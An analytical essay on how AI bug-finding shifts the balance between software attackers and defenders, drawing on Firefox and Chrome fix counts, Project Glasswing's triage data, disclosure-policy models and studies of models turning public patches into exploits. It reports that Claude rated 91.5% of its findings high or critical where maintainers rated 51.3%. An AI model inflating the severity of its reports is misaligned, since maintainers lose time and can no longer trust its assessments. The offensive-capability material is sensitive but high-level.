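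Even 30% overstates how thoroughly the code was tested, because a line counts as covered once any input runs it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a flaw in how Firefox lays out tables. A web page can ask for a cell that stretches to the bottom of its table, and if the table has more than 65,535 rows, the cell's height overflows a 16-bit field. Fuzzers missed this flaw for years, and they could easily have run the relevant lines many times without producing a table that long.

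Google publishes coverage reports for OSS-Fuzz projects, and an attacker can use them to find functions that the fuzzers never reach. An attacker who searches those functions deliberately reduces overlap with the bugs defenders find, which the simple model of two searchers working at random doesn't account for.

### What the next flaw costs

Böhme and Falk's *Fuzzing* (2020) measured how adding machines affects the search for software flaws. They ran two fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, a searcher can find the same flaws in half the time. But each additional flaw found in the same time might require doubling the number of machines, so the number needed grows exponentially.

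The reason is that flaws differ enormously in how rarely a generated input triggers them. Suppose a program's easiest flaw takes one machine a day to find on average, the next takes two days, the next four, and so on without end. Someone who spends n machine-days then finds about log₂ n flaws, plus a constant. Let a defender spend D machine-days and an attacker A, with the same fuzzer on the same program. Together they find what a single searcher would find with A + D. Subtracting what the defender finds leaves the attacker's zero-days, if the defender fixes everything:

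expected zero-days ≈ log₂(A + D) − log₂ D = log₂(1 + A ÷ D)

With equal effort, the attacker finds one zero-day on average. With a tenth of the defender's machines, the attacker finds about 0.14, and with ten times as many, about 3.5. If both sides double their machines, the attacker's average stays the same, because there are always harder flaws left to find. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, by contrast, the number of flaws is fixed, so an increase on both sides eventually helps the defender.

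When both sides fuzz the same code, the side with more machines has the advantage. For projects in OSS-Fuzz, that is usually the defender, since few attackers can outspend Google. But by the same formula, attackers have the advantage in code that defenders have barely fuzzed. If defenders have spent one machine-day on a neglected function and an attacker spends a thousand, the attacker can expect to find about ten zero-days. Fuzzing has probably helped defenders in the code it covers well and given attackers a good reason to look for bugs elsewhere.

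### The argument that AI makes search dense

Experts are scarce, so people search code for flaws only sparsely. Fuzzing also needed experts, who had to write a harness for each new target. An influential argument from 2026 is that AI removes this limit because a language model can read almost any code with the same short instruction. Defenders could therefore search everything, and scanning code before release would keep new flaws from reaching users. If attackers and defenders use the same model on the same code, they should also find more of the same flaws.

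Much depends on whether each new generation of models will uncover another layer of subtler flaws. Proponents of the dense-search view think that severe flaws are mostly shallow, meaning that anyone who reads the right lines can easily spot them. One estimate is that Mythos Preview, together with the earlier models and other tools already applied, had found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview did. The figure is a best guess, not a measurement, but the prediction is useful because results from later models could disprove it.

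The proponents allow some exceptions, including race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and use-after-free errors, where a program keeps using memory it has already released. The second exception matters because use-after-free errors are among the most common serious flaws in browsers. The argument is therefore weakest for the programs with the best public data.

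Undiscovered flaws are hard to count, so DARPA, the US military's research agency, planted known ones in the software for its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' automated systems used language models, fuzzers and other tools to search open-source projects containing 63 planted flaws. Together they found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 flaws that the organizers hadn't planted.

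Finding 86% of the planted flaws is dense search by any definition, but the projects came with working harnesses, which made the search easier, and the figure combines the results of all seven systems. An attacker with the same combined results would still have had 11 planted flaws that the systems had found but not patched. The systems also found 18 real flaws, but the total number of real flaws is unknown, so the contest can't show what share of ordinary flaws the systems would find.

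Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos Preview supports a more cautious conclusion about discovery than the dense-search argument does. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also jumped, with Anthropic committing up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations early access to the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. According to the security company AISLE, even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but the result suggests that many of the new finds came from looking at code that nobody had examined this way.

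The same analysis includes the best candidate for a program whose bugs have nearly all been found. This is curl, a widely used library for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. This result may not generalize to other programs. Stanislav Fort of AISLE reports that the company still finds zero-days in programs that Mythos Preview has already searched, including FreeBSD, an operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model. AISLE sells a competing product, so it has an incentive to look for such cases, but even a few show that one model's search was incomplete.

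### Firefox after three models

Firefox is the nearest thing to a repeated experiment. Three AI models have searched it in turn, and the numbers that people quote rise sharply and then fall:

| Period | Model | Who ran the search | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks in January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 22 |
| Fixed in Firefox 150, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Mozilla | 271 |
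| Announced by November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | 81 |

The three numbers each measure something different, so they don't by themselves show that a better tool found most of the existing bugs and left fewer for the next one, though that may have happened.

The 22 flaws that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox understate what it could do, because Mozilla later found many more with the same model after building its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that the 22 came from 112 submissions over two weeks. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reports Claude Opus 4.6 Discovered 22 New Vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026) adds that 14 were of high severity, nearly a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found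 over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as Opus 4.6 had in Firefox 148. Some of that increase is due to the work of Mozilla's engineers.

Mozilla's system gives each copy of the model a file, tells it that the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The model forms a hypothesis, writes a test, runs it and revises. If the test doesn't reproduce the problem, the system drops the finding, which removes most of the plausible but false reports that had made earlier models useless for this work. Other parts of the system discard duplicates and pass the rest to engineers. The model can also assume that an attacker already controls what is inside the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs web pages, and look for ways out. Such escapes are very hard to find with fuzzers.

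Mozilla says it fixed 423 security bugs in April. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found the other 111 itself: about a third with Mythos Preview for other releases, a third with other models, and a third with fuzzing and similar methods. AI models in Mozilla's own system found about 345 of the total, or roughly four fifths. Outsiders and older methods found the remaining 78 or so. That is more than three times the 2025 average from all sources, which Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) puts at 21.5 a month. Some of the outsiders were probably using AI too. Even so, people were clearly searching Firefox much harder than before, regardless of the model.

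The figure of 81 comes from OpenAI. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the company sent Mozilla suggested fixes along with the flaws, and that Mozilla rated them high severity. Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 159, which came out on October 27, listed 167 flaws, but that count covers everyone's finds in one release rather than one model's. 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, dates the 81 to the months since April, which would spread them over several releases. An advisory from the time of Firefox 154 had already credited an OpenAI researcher with finding a flaw (Mozilla, 2026). News Wire's *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes* (2026) counted 41 entries for Firefox 159 that name OpenAI staff or the company's Codex Security tool. Some or all of those 41 may be among the 81.

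Mozilla has also changed how it counts the memory-safety flaws it finds itself. It used to group them under a single public identifier, and now publishes an advisory entry for each (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that counts of these identifiers are not a reliable measure of security. In Firefox 150, for example, three entries covered 316 bugs between them.

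Counting bugs instead of entries makes the decline much harder to see. Firefox 150 followed a cycle of about four weeks, so 316 internally found bugs come to about 79 a week. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) notes that Firefox now has a two-week cycle, so 167 flaws come to about 84 a week. These rates give little reason to think Firefox was running out of flaws, though only the later figure includes outside reports, and a single release can be unusual.

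The estimate of 70% to 80% doesn't fit well either. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws, including 180 of high severity. If those 180 were 70% to 80% of the high-severity total, between 45 and 77 remained, but Firefox 159 alone fixed 108, by News Wire's figures. The estimate could still be right. Some of the 108 may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April, and counting the severe flaws that other tools found would raise the number expected to remain. Mozilla had also directed its search at selected files and functions, so much of Firefox may not count as reviewed. But in that case the search of Firefox as a whole was still far from dense, and Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all of the browser's old bugs.

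Effort kept changing too. 何 reports that security fixes now take 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, compared with about 10% a year earlier. That alone could keep the number of fixes high. Also, when two models could both find a flaw, only the first to find it gets the credit, because the flaw is then fixed. GPT-6 Cyber might have been able to find all 271 of Mythos Preview's flaws and would still have got no credit for any of them. The sequence of 22, 271 and 81 therefore gives no information about how many of the same flaws the models could find, which is the quantity that matters.

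The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, described the defects as "finite" and thinks defenders can finally find them all. Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. I think the second remark matters more for the balance between defenders and attackers, because it means skilled attackers could also have found these flaws, and some may have.

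### Chrome and the supply of new flaws

Google's Chrome browser had a similar surge. Security Boulevard's *Google Patches 429 Chrome Vulnerabilities in Major Browser Update* (2026) reports 127 security fixes in the May 5 release, 151 in a May 27 update, and 429 in Chrome 149 in June. SecurityWeek's *Chrome 149 Patches 429 Vulnerabilities* calls that a record for a single Chrome release. In August, Google (2026) listed 327 fixes for Chrome 152. These updates cover different lengths of time, so the drop from 429 to 327 is weak evidence of a slowdown.

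About three quarters of the 429 flaws were of medium or low severity. heise online's *Google Chrome* lists 22 as critical, 87 as high, 226 as medium and 94 as low. If serious flaws were becoming scarce, Google would probably have to pay more for them, but it cut its bug bounties in April. SecurityWeek connects the cut to the large number of bugs found with AI. Google still paid $97,000 for the worst flaw in Chrome 149.

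Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a sandbox escape in Chrome that survived for more than 13 years before an AI search found it. But Google also says that bulk scans of the whole program can't keep up with its developers' changes, and it now has models check each change as developers submit it. A change that contains no mistake can still create a vulnerability by making older, previously harmless code unsafe. Code that a model has already searched can therefore gain new flaws even if nobody has edited it.

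### What attackers have found

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit in criminal hands that the group believed AI had helped to make. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google thinks it may have stopped them by finding the exploit first and alerting the software's maker. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed the second step of login in a popular open-source administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. The evidence that AI helped is circumstantial but fairly convincing. The script had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments, and a severity score that appeared to be invented.

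The flaw was a logic error: a developer had written an exception into the login code that trusted something it shouldn't have. Fuzzers miss this kind of flaw because it doesn't corrupt memory or cause a crash. Google Threat Intelligence Group also saw attackers give a model more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases, which can steer it toward logic flaws it might otherwise miss. Google saw a group it links to China use a model to look for flaws in router software, too. Attackers and defenders with the same model may still find different flaws if one side searches browsers and the other searches routers.

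AI may also change the kind of flaw that people find. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that a September 2026 Google study found AI-discovered flaws were more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine. This could be because models are good at finding such flaws, or because people point models at the code where such flaws would do the most damage. Either way, a missed flaw of this kind harms the defender more than an average one, so a simple count of the remaining flaws will understate the risk.

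### The verdict on depletion

Counts of fixes can't show whether a program is running out of flaws. A convincing test would have a second model search the version of Firefox from before the April fixes, without access to the first model's results. If the second model found 300 flaws, and 240 of them were among Mythos Preview's 271, the capture-recapture method would estimate the total at about 339, of which the two models together would have found 331. If only 60 were on both lists, the estimate would be about 1,355, and both models would have missed most of the flaws. The fixes are now public, so a newer model may have learned them in training. It would be better to run both searches at the same time, before anyone publishes a fix.

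Such a test should use models from different developers, so that similar methods don't inflate the overlap, and record the cost of finding each additional flaw. If Böhme and Falk's result carries over to AI, that cost will rise steeply well before the flaws run out, and an attacker with a large enough budget could keep searching after the defender has stopped. If the program is still changing, the age of the flaws also matters, because most new finds should be in recent code once few old flaws remain. Mozilla's advisories list the reporter and severity of each flaw but not its age.

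No program has clearly passed a test like this. Curl comes closest, but one search by one model that found little is weak evidence, especially since Fort's company keeps finding flaws that Mythos Preview missed in other programs. In Firefox and Chrome, AI search has helped remove hundreds of flaws that attackers could have used, and defenders are very likely better off. But the evidence so far doesn't show that either browser has reached the point where further improvements in search would favor defenders if attackers had them too.

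## How fast a known flaw is repaired, and the rules for disclosing it

The flaws that AI models found in Firefox and Chrome stopped being useful to attackers only when people's browsers installed the fixes. Likewise, any tool that reveals flaws helps defenders only if fixes reach the affected machines before attackers have working exploits. This is difficult because publishing a fix usually shows attackers where the flaw was.

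### Four delays

Before a flaw is gone from a machine, someone has to confirm that it is real, report it to the software's maker, write and test a fix, and install it. During the first three steps, the flaw endangers users only if somebody else finds it too, so the risk depends on how likely different people are to find the same flaw. Once the fix is public, anyone can study it to learn about the flaw. In open-source software, the fix is often public days or weeks before users can install it, because developers add it to the public code before they release a version that contains it.

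The delay in installing a fix matters most when attackers write exploits quickly. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining unpatched machines each week. If attackers take four weeks to write an exploit, about 6% of the machines are still unpatched by then, compared with 91% if they take one day. To get back to 6%, owners would have to halve the number of unpatched machines every six hours.

A faster bug-finder doesn't by itself shorten any of these delays. It may lengthen them, since the extra reports go to the same people.

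### What a deadline does

Disclosure rules affect how much a maker gains by fixing a flaw quickly. If the finder tells only the maker, the maker has little reason to hurry, because it pays for the fix while its customers suffer most of the break-ins. Immediate publication pressures the maker and lets users protect themselves, for instance by switching off the faulty feature, but it also informs attackers. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately, then publishes it when a fix is ready or a deadline passes.

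Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled a public body that sets the deadline and a maker that then decides when to release the fix. A simplified version shows why a deadline can beat both extremes. Suppose that a fix delivered in t days costs the maker a ÷ t, because rushing is expensive, and that customers lose b for every day the flaw stays open. The maker bears only a share λ of those losses, so it minimizes

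a ÷ t + λ × b × t

and delivers the fix after √(a ÷ (λ × b)) days. The best time for everyone together would be √(a ÷ b). If a ÷ b is 900 and the maker bears a ninth of the losses, it takes 90 days when 30 would be best.

Now suppose that publication makes the daily losses ten times as large. With a 30-day deadline, the maker delivers the fix on day 30, since each further day would cost it more than it saves. With a 20-day deadline, hurrying that much isn't worth it to the maker, so it delivers after about 28 days, and attackers have the details for more than a week before the fix. Arora, Telang and Xu likewise found that makers typically deliver later than is best for society, and that a shorter deadline can correct this.

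*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that publishing a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. The published flaws weren't chosen at random, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

Attackers also respond to fixes. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that a fix for a flaw the public hadn't known about set off a spike in attacks that later subsided, while a fix for an already public flaw reduced attacks.

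Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before the flaws were disclosed, 11 of which nobody had previously recognized as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, mostly against few machines. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

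If we count every attack equally, these results support Rescorla's assumption that secret use of a flaw does less harm than public use. But ten months of undetected spying on a well-chosen target could easily do more damage than infecting thousands of home computers.

The best-known deadline belongs to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Since 2014 it has given makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Schoen (2022), in *A walk through Project Zero metrics*, reported that makers had fixed 93.4% of the 376 flaws the team sent them between 2019 and 2021. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 over three years. Most of the reports went to Microsoft, Apple and Google, which have full-time security staff, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast volunteers fix flaws.

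When the maker of a shared component fixes a flaw, every product that contains the component has to adopt the fix, and many are slow to do so. Project Zero's 90-day deadline had never covered this delay, so the team changed its rules in 2025. Willis (2025), in *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition*, announced a trial in which the team says publicly, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, so that makers further down the chain can prepare for a fix. The team withholds the technical details, which in 2025 seemed enough to keep attackers from benefiting.

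### Governments that keep flaws

A government that learns of a flaw may prefer to exploit it rather than disclose it. In the United States, agencies with offensive and defensive duties make this choice together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. They weigh, among other things, how widely the software is used and how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw. The government says it disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including ten it first considered in earlier years. It did not say how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate the share it discloses.

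The best-known failure of this kind involved EternalBlue, the exploit behind WannaCry. *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose* (Nakashima and Timberg, 2017) reports that the National Security Agency used the exploit for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. Computer owners then had 59 days to install Microsoft's fix before WannaCry struck. The agency's secrecy and the owners' slowness both contributed to the damage.

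China has gone further since September 2021, requiring makers of network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. Researchers may not give unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the maker. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of Hand*, traced how these reports reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. The state can therefore learn of a flaw long before users have a fix, and if it uses the reports to mount attacks, they help an attacker before they help defenders.

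The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires fast reporting, but only of flaws that attackers are already using. From September 11, 2026, makers must send national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency an early warning within 24 hours of learning about such an attack, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. At least one attacker already knows about each of these flaws, so reporting them reveals less than it would in China. But the recipients still build up a list of unfixed flaws that would be useful to other attackers.

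Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, in *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, used game theory to work out when states would disclose the software flaws they find. In their model, two rival states run the same software. A state that finds a flaw can either disclose it, which gives both states 0, or stockpile it. If only one state holds the flaw, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1. If both hold it, these effects cancel. As long as nobody discloses the flaw, criminals may find it too, which lowers each state's payoff by a further δ. A state that finds a flaw doesn't know whether its rival already has it.

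Mutual disclosure is unstable in this game whenever δ is below 1. If the rival always discloses, a state loses nothing by stockpiling a flaw, because either the rival never finds it, or the rival discloses it and the maker repairs it for both. As δ grows, one state starts to disclose, usually the less skilled one.

Moore and colleagues also let the chance of rediscovery, r, vary separately. For two equally skilled states, their conditions reduce to a simple rule. Both can settle into stockpiling if

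δ ≤ (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

At a rediscovery rate of 10%, which they considered realistic for Windows, both states keep stockpiling until the harm from crime reaches about 82% of the value of an exclusive flaw. At a rediscovery rate of 80%, the states stop once the harm passes 11%. AI tools that lead rivals to the same flaws should therefore make stockpiling less attractive. However, the model assumes that the maker fixes a disclosed flaw immediately and everywhere. If a fix exposes owners who are slow to install it to weeks of attack, disclosure does net harm to a state with many such owners, and stockpiling becomes more attractive again.

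### The Glasswing funnel

Project Glasswing shows what happens to the first three delays when discovery becomes cheap. Besides giving partners access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May 2026, Anthropic reported these totals:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Findings of any severity, by the model's estimate | 23,019 |
| Findings the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
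| Of those, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The number of serious flaws drops steeply between confirmation and repair. Anthropic had not yet reported most of those it had confirmed, and maintainers had fixed 14% of those it had reported. Not every reported flaw had been confirmed first, because some maintainers asked for reports that nobody had checked.

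Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of fixes. Most reports were still well within the 90 days its policy allows. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Maintainers of free software were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

If the 90-day window had been the main reason so few flaws were fixed, many more should have been fixed by September. Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Findings had risen to 26,153, of which 2,736 were in the ledger and 202 of those were marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and nobody outside the company can tell which number is right. Both counts include minor flaws, so neither is comparable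 with the 75 of 530.

Even the higher number, 421 fixes in five months, is small compared with the nearly 3,900 open-source findings that Anthropic had expected to turn out to be real and serious. At that rate, clearing them would take almost four years, even if every fix went to one of them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them, which seems to be the right response.

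In an early critique, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched, called the data "fishy" and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. The complaint about patching has held up well. The criticism about withheld details is harder to accept in full, because publishing details of unrepaired flaws would have revealed them to attackers. But Anthropic could have released better totals without that risk, and the mismatch between 202 and 421 suggests that it should have.

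Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its reviewed findings are real, since the ledger has more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. This comparison is misleading, because withdrawing a report takes much less time than fixing a flaw. The 245 withdrawn entries are 9% of the ledger, about the share of false findings that Anthropic's figure implies. The withdrawn share could still rise as maintainers work through the other 2,096 reports.

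His point about severity is stronger. Among the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Exaggerated ratings waste the time of maintainers who are already short of it, because they have to work out for themselves which reports are urgent.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, had the same problem on a small scale, since only one of Mythos Preview's five findings in curl was a real vulnerability. Curl had already suffered from careless use of AI. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) explained that the project would stop paying for reports after the share that were real fell below one in twenty. A bounty works when a convincing report takes skill to write, but if anyone can generate one in a minute, the bounty encourages people to send reports that waste the maintainers' time.

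Firms that search their own code do far better at repairing flaws. Anthropic says that business customers used a less capable, publicly available model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These customers didn't have to report the flaws to outsiders and could pay their own engineers to write the fixes. The number of flaws fixed therefore depends less on how many a tool finds than on whether the person running it can also change the code.

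If only Anthropic knows which flaws are in its backlog, users are about as safe as they were before. But Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody else had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them, so other people are finding some of the same ones. Attackers had reportedly used only about 1% of AI-discovered flaws by July (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*), but that low rate doesn't justify keeping a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws that someone could steal.

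### From fix to exploit in hours

Writing more fixes faster creates another problem, because anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can see where the fix was made. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that Mozilla keeps its bug records closed until most users have updated, but the changed code is public. Experts used to need days or weeks to identify the flaw from the change and develop an exploit for it.

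Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how well Anthropic's models could turn security fixes into exploits, using 18 past fixes to the part of Firefox that runs programs in web pages. Working from these fixes, Mythos Preview crashed the unfixed version in 14 cases and built eight working exploits. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about twelve hours. The median time between the public code change and its release to users was 19 days.

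The test ran this component alone, so none of the eight exploits would have taken over a real user's computer unless the attacker also escaped the browser's sandbox. The results were similar on Windows, whose source code Microsoft keeps private. Given 21 fixes, the model wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary account full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Installing such a fix may take a week or more, even across a well-managed fleet of Windows machines. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a real attacker must also choose targets, get onto their machines and avoid detection, and these steps didn't become any faster.

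In June, one could still point out that Mythos Preview was available only to selected organizations, but by October this was much less reassuring. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Using only what was public on the day of each release, GLM 5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. The attacks worked against the whole browser, and visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

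Preparing the experiment cost over $100,000, which a first-time attacker would have to pay in some form. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Ament and colleagues failed to break Chrome, although they spent about as much on it. They don't regard this as strong evidence of safety, since stronger open models were about to appear. But the result suggests that the patch gap is more dangerous in some programs than in others, even with the same attacker.

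Mozilla issued its own warning that month. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla had seen signs that, once fixes were public, GLM 5.3 could exploit some of the flaws that stronger models had found. This complicates the case for giving defenders the best models first. The stronger model finds the flaw, which is the hard part, and the published fix then reveals it to attackers who couldn't have found it themselves. Mozilla had published more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025, which gave attackers far more hints.

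Mozilla responded by shortening the gap between a fix becoming public and users being able to install it, and by making each fix less useful to attackers. Firefox now gets weekly updates, and Mozilla again keeps each fix's tests secret until users can install the fix, because the tests can reveal how to trigger the flaw. Antipov also describes a plan to release fixes for different layers of the browser at different times. A full takeover requires at least one flaw in the process that displays pages and another in the sandbox. If the gaps for these two layers never overlap, the public fixes will expose only one of the two kinds of flaw at a time. Mozilla hasn't said when this will start, and new versions will still need several days of testing.

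Criminals had by then begun to automate the same work. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google's researchers found such a system on an exposed server in the autumn. It monitored fixes to popular web applications, drafted exploits and ran them with no human involved. The server also held data from victims. Two months earlier, Google had said it had never seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind on real targets.

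Riley's article describes another case with equally worrying timing. In late August, attackers used two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software as zero-days, before the flaws became public. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers using AI models had working exploits. Four days after disclosure, attackers who had probably also used AI began a campaign that eventually hit hundreds of organizations. In one of them, the intruders gained administrative control of the network within minutes.

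Attackers may not need the fix to find the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. He found that his AI agents could locate a flaw before any public patch existed when he told them only roughly what it was about. This is one person's experience with one piece of software, but it threatens every arrangement that relies on giving a few people limited information in advance. Project Zero's early notices name only a product and a date, which is less than Madhavapeddy's agents had, but an attacker can still learn from them where to search and that there is a flaw to find.

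### What the exploitation figures measure

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the most widely quoted figures on how quickly attackers act. They give the average time from the release of a fix to the first known attack:

| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2025 | −7 days |

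The average time from a fix's release to exploitation can be negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers use before there is a fix. A few more zero-days can pull the average below zero even if nobody gets any faster at studying fixes. The average is also sensitive to extreme cases. Mandiant's *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) notes that the five-day average for 2023 leaves out 15 of them, and that including them raises it to 47 days.

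Figures for N-days alone are more useful here. A 2020 Mandiant analysis, cited by Xiao and colleagues, found that attackers had exploited 9 of 25 flaws (36%) within a month. For 41 flaws from 2023, Mandiant put the share at 56%. Exploitation did speed up, but much less than the fall from 63 days to 5 suggests, and it did so before AI models were any good at exploiting flaws.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributes the rise to attackers exploiting known flaws faster, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Total disclosures also doubled between January and August, so attackers had many more flaws to choose from.

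### A flaw with no patch gap

Some flaws can be dealt with without users having to install a patch. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard, was a proposed method for signing digital documents so that even a quantum computer couldn't forge the signature. Experts had examined it for two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

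Nobody was using HAWK yet, so attackers could not use the attack against anyone. If the same tool had found the same flaw ten years later, with HAWK built into millions of devices, replacing it could have taken years, and everyone would have known about the weakness in the meantime. Searching for flaws before release is therefore the use of a bug-finder that most clearly favors defenders, and it needs no disclosure rule.

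### The verdict on speed of repair

The criterion is valid, but it applies to a tool together with the software it searches, as Rescorla's inequality shows. AI raises p, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw, which favors reporting. Where owners are slow to install fixes, AI also raises C_pub, the damage from attacks after publication, because more machines are still unpatched when an exploit appears. If C_pub triples from a level equal to the damage from secret attacks, p must exceed 75% rather than 50% for reporting to be worthwhile.

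Defenders benefit most when the flaw is in an online service, because the company that runs the service can fix its own servers before disclosing anything. C_pub is therefore close to zero, and nearly every flaw is worth finding. Finding flaws in browsers and other programs that update themselves still helps defenders more than attackers, provided that the maker keeps the fix private until it can ship and then ships it within hours or days. A 19-day wait between publishing the fix's code and releasing the update was tolerable when experts needed weeks to write an exploit, but it no longer is.

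Coordinated disclosure with a deadline remains the best general rule, because makers are slow without a deadline and immediate publication now gives attackers a working exploit almost at once. But the delay between releasing a fix and publishing the details has lost much of its value. Anthropic, like Project Zero, usually waits some weeks to give users time to install the fix. If a model can recover the details from the fix in an afternoon, the wait mainly protects users from attackers who don't try to do so. A better rule would add a second deadline for getting the fix to most users, counted from the first public trace of the fix.

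No disclosure rule can protect a hospital scanner or factory controller that gets updates once a year. Publishing a fix shows attackers the flaw, while secrecy leaves the machine open to anyone with a model good enough to find it. For such machines, a better bug-finder probably favors attackers until the owners can isolate or replace them. Government stockpiles of undisclosed flaws seem harder to justify than they used to, since other states' models can probably find the same flaws. The hardest case is the volunteer-run library that thousands of products depend on. Its maintainers have to discuss fixes in public, wait for others to adopt them and read all the machine-written reports they receive. Anthropic's funnel suggests that they were already overloaded in the spring of 2026.

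## Removing a whole class of flaws: memory-safe languages

Some technologies make a type of mistake impossible, so defenders don't have to find and repair each instance before attackers find it. Such a technology favors defenders if it also gives attackers nothing they can use. The best-documented example is the memory-safe programming language, which prevents a program from accessing memory it hasn't reserved or has already released.

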